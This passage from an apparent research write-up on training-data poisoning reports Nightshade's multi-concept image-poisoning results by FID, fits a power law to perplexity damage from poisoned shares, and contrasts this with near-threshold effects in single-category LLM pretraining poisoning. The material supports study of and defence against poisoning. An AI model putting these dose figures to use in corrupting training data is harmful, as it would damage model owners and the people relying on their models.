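Nightshade is a second example of overall damage. Shan and colleagues poisoned many unrelated concepts in one model, using 100 poisoned images per concept on top of an update of 100,000 clean images. They measured image quality by FID score, where lower is better.

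| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned share of the update | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 9% | 28.5 |
| 250 | 20% | 39.6 |
| 500 | 33% | 47.4 |
| A model that outputs random noise | – | 49.4 |

Destroying one concept took about 0.1% of the update, while ruining the model took a fifth or more. In this table, as in the perplexity measurements, quality gets steadily worse until hardly any is left, and there is no share at which the model suddenly fails.

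Under a power law, any share of poison above zero does some damage, so there is no threshold. An owner who wants a limit must choose a tolerable increase in perplexity, Δ*, which gives a permitted share of (Δ*/C)^(1/a). Halving Δ* halves the permitted share if a = 1 but reduces it by only 29% if a = 2.

This is consistent with a breakdown point. Even the median drifts before it breaks down, and the power law describes that kind of drift. The curve was fitted to small increases, so it cannot be used to predict whether perplexity would jump at some larger share.

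The effect of poisoning on a single category comes closer to having a threshold. In pretraining, 100 poisoned documents had no effect and 250 worked every time, and in *SilentCall* the change came between 750 and about 1,000 examples. An average over all text can hide such a change. If the model's loss rises by 5 on a kind of text that makes up 0.1% of the test data, perplexity on that text rises about 150-fold, but overall perplexity rises by only 0.5%.
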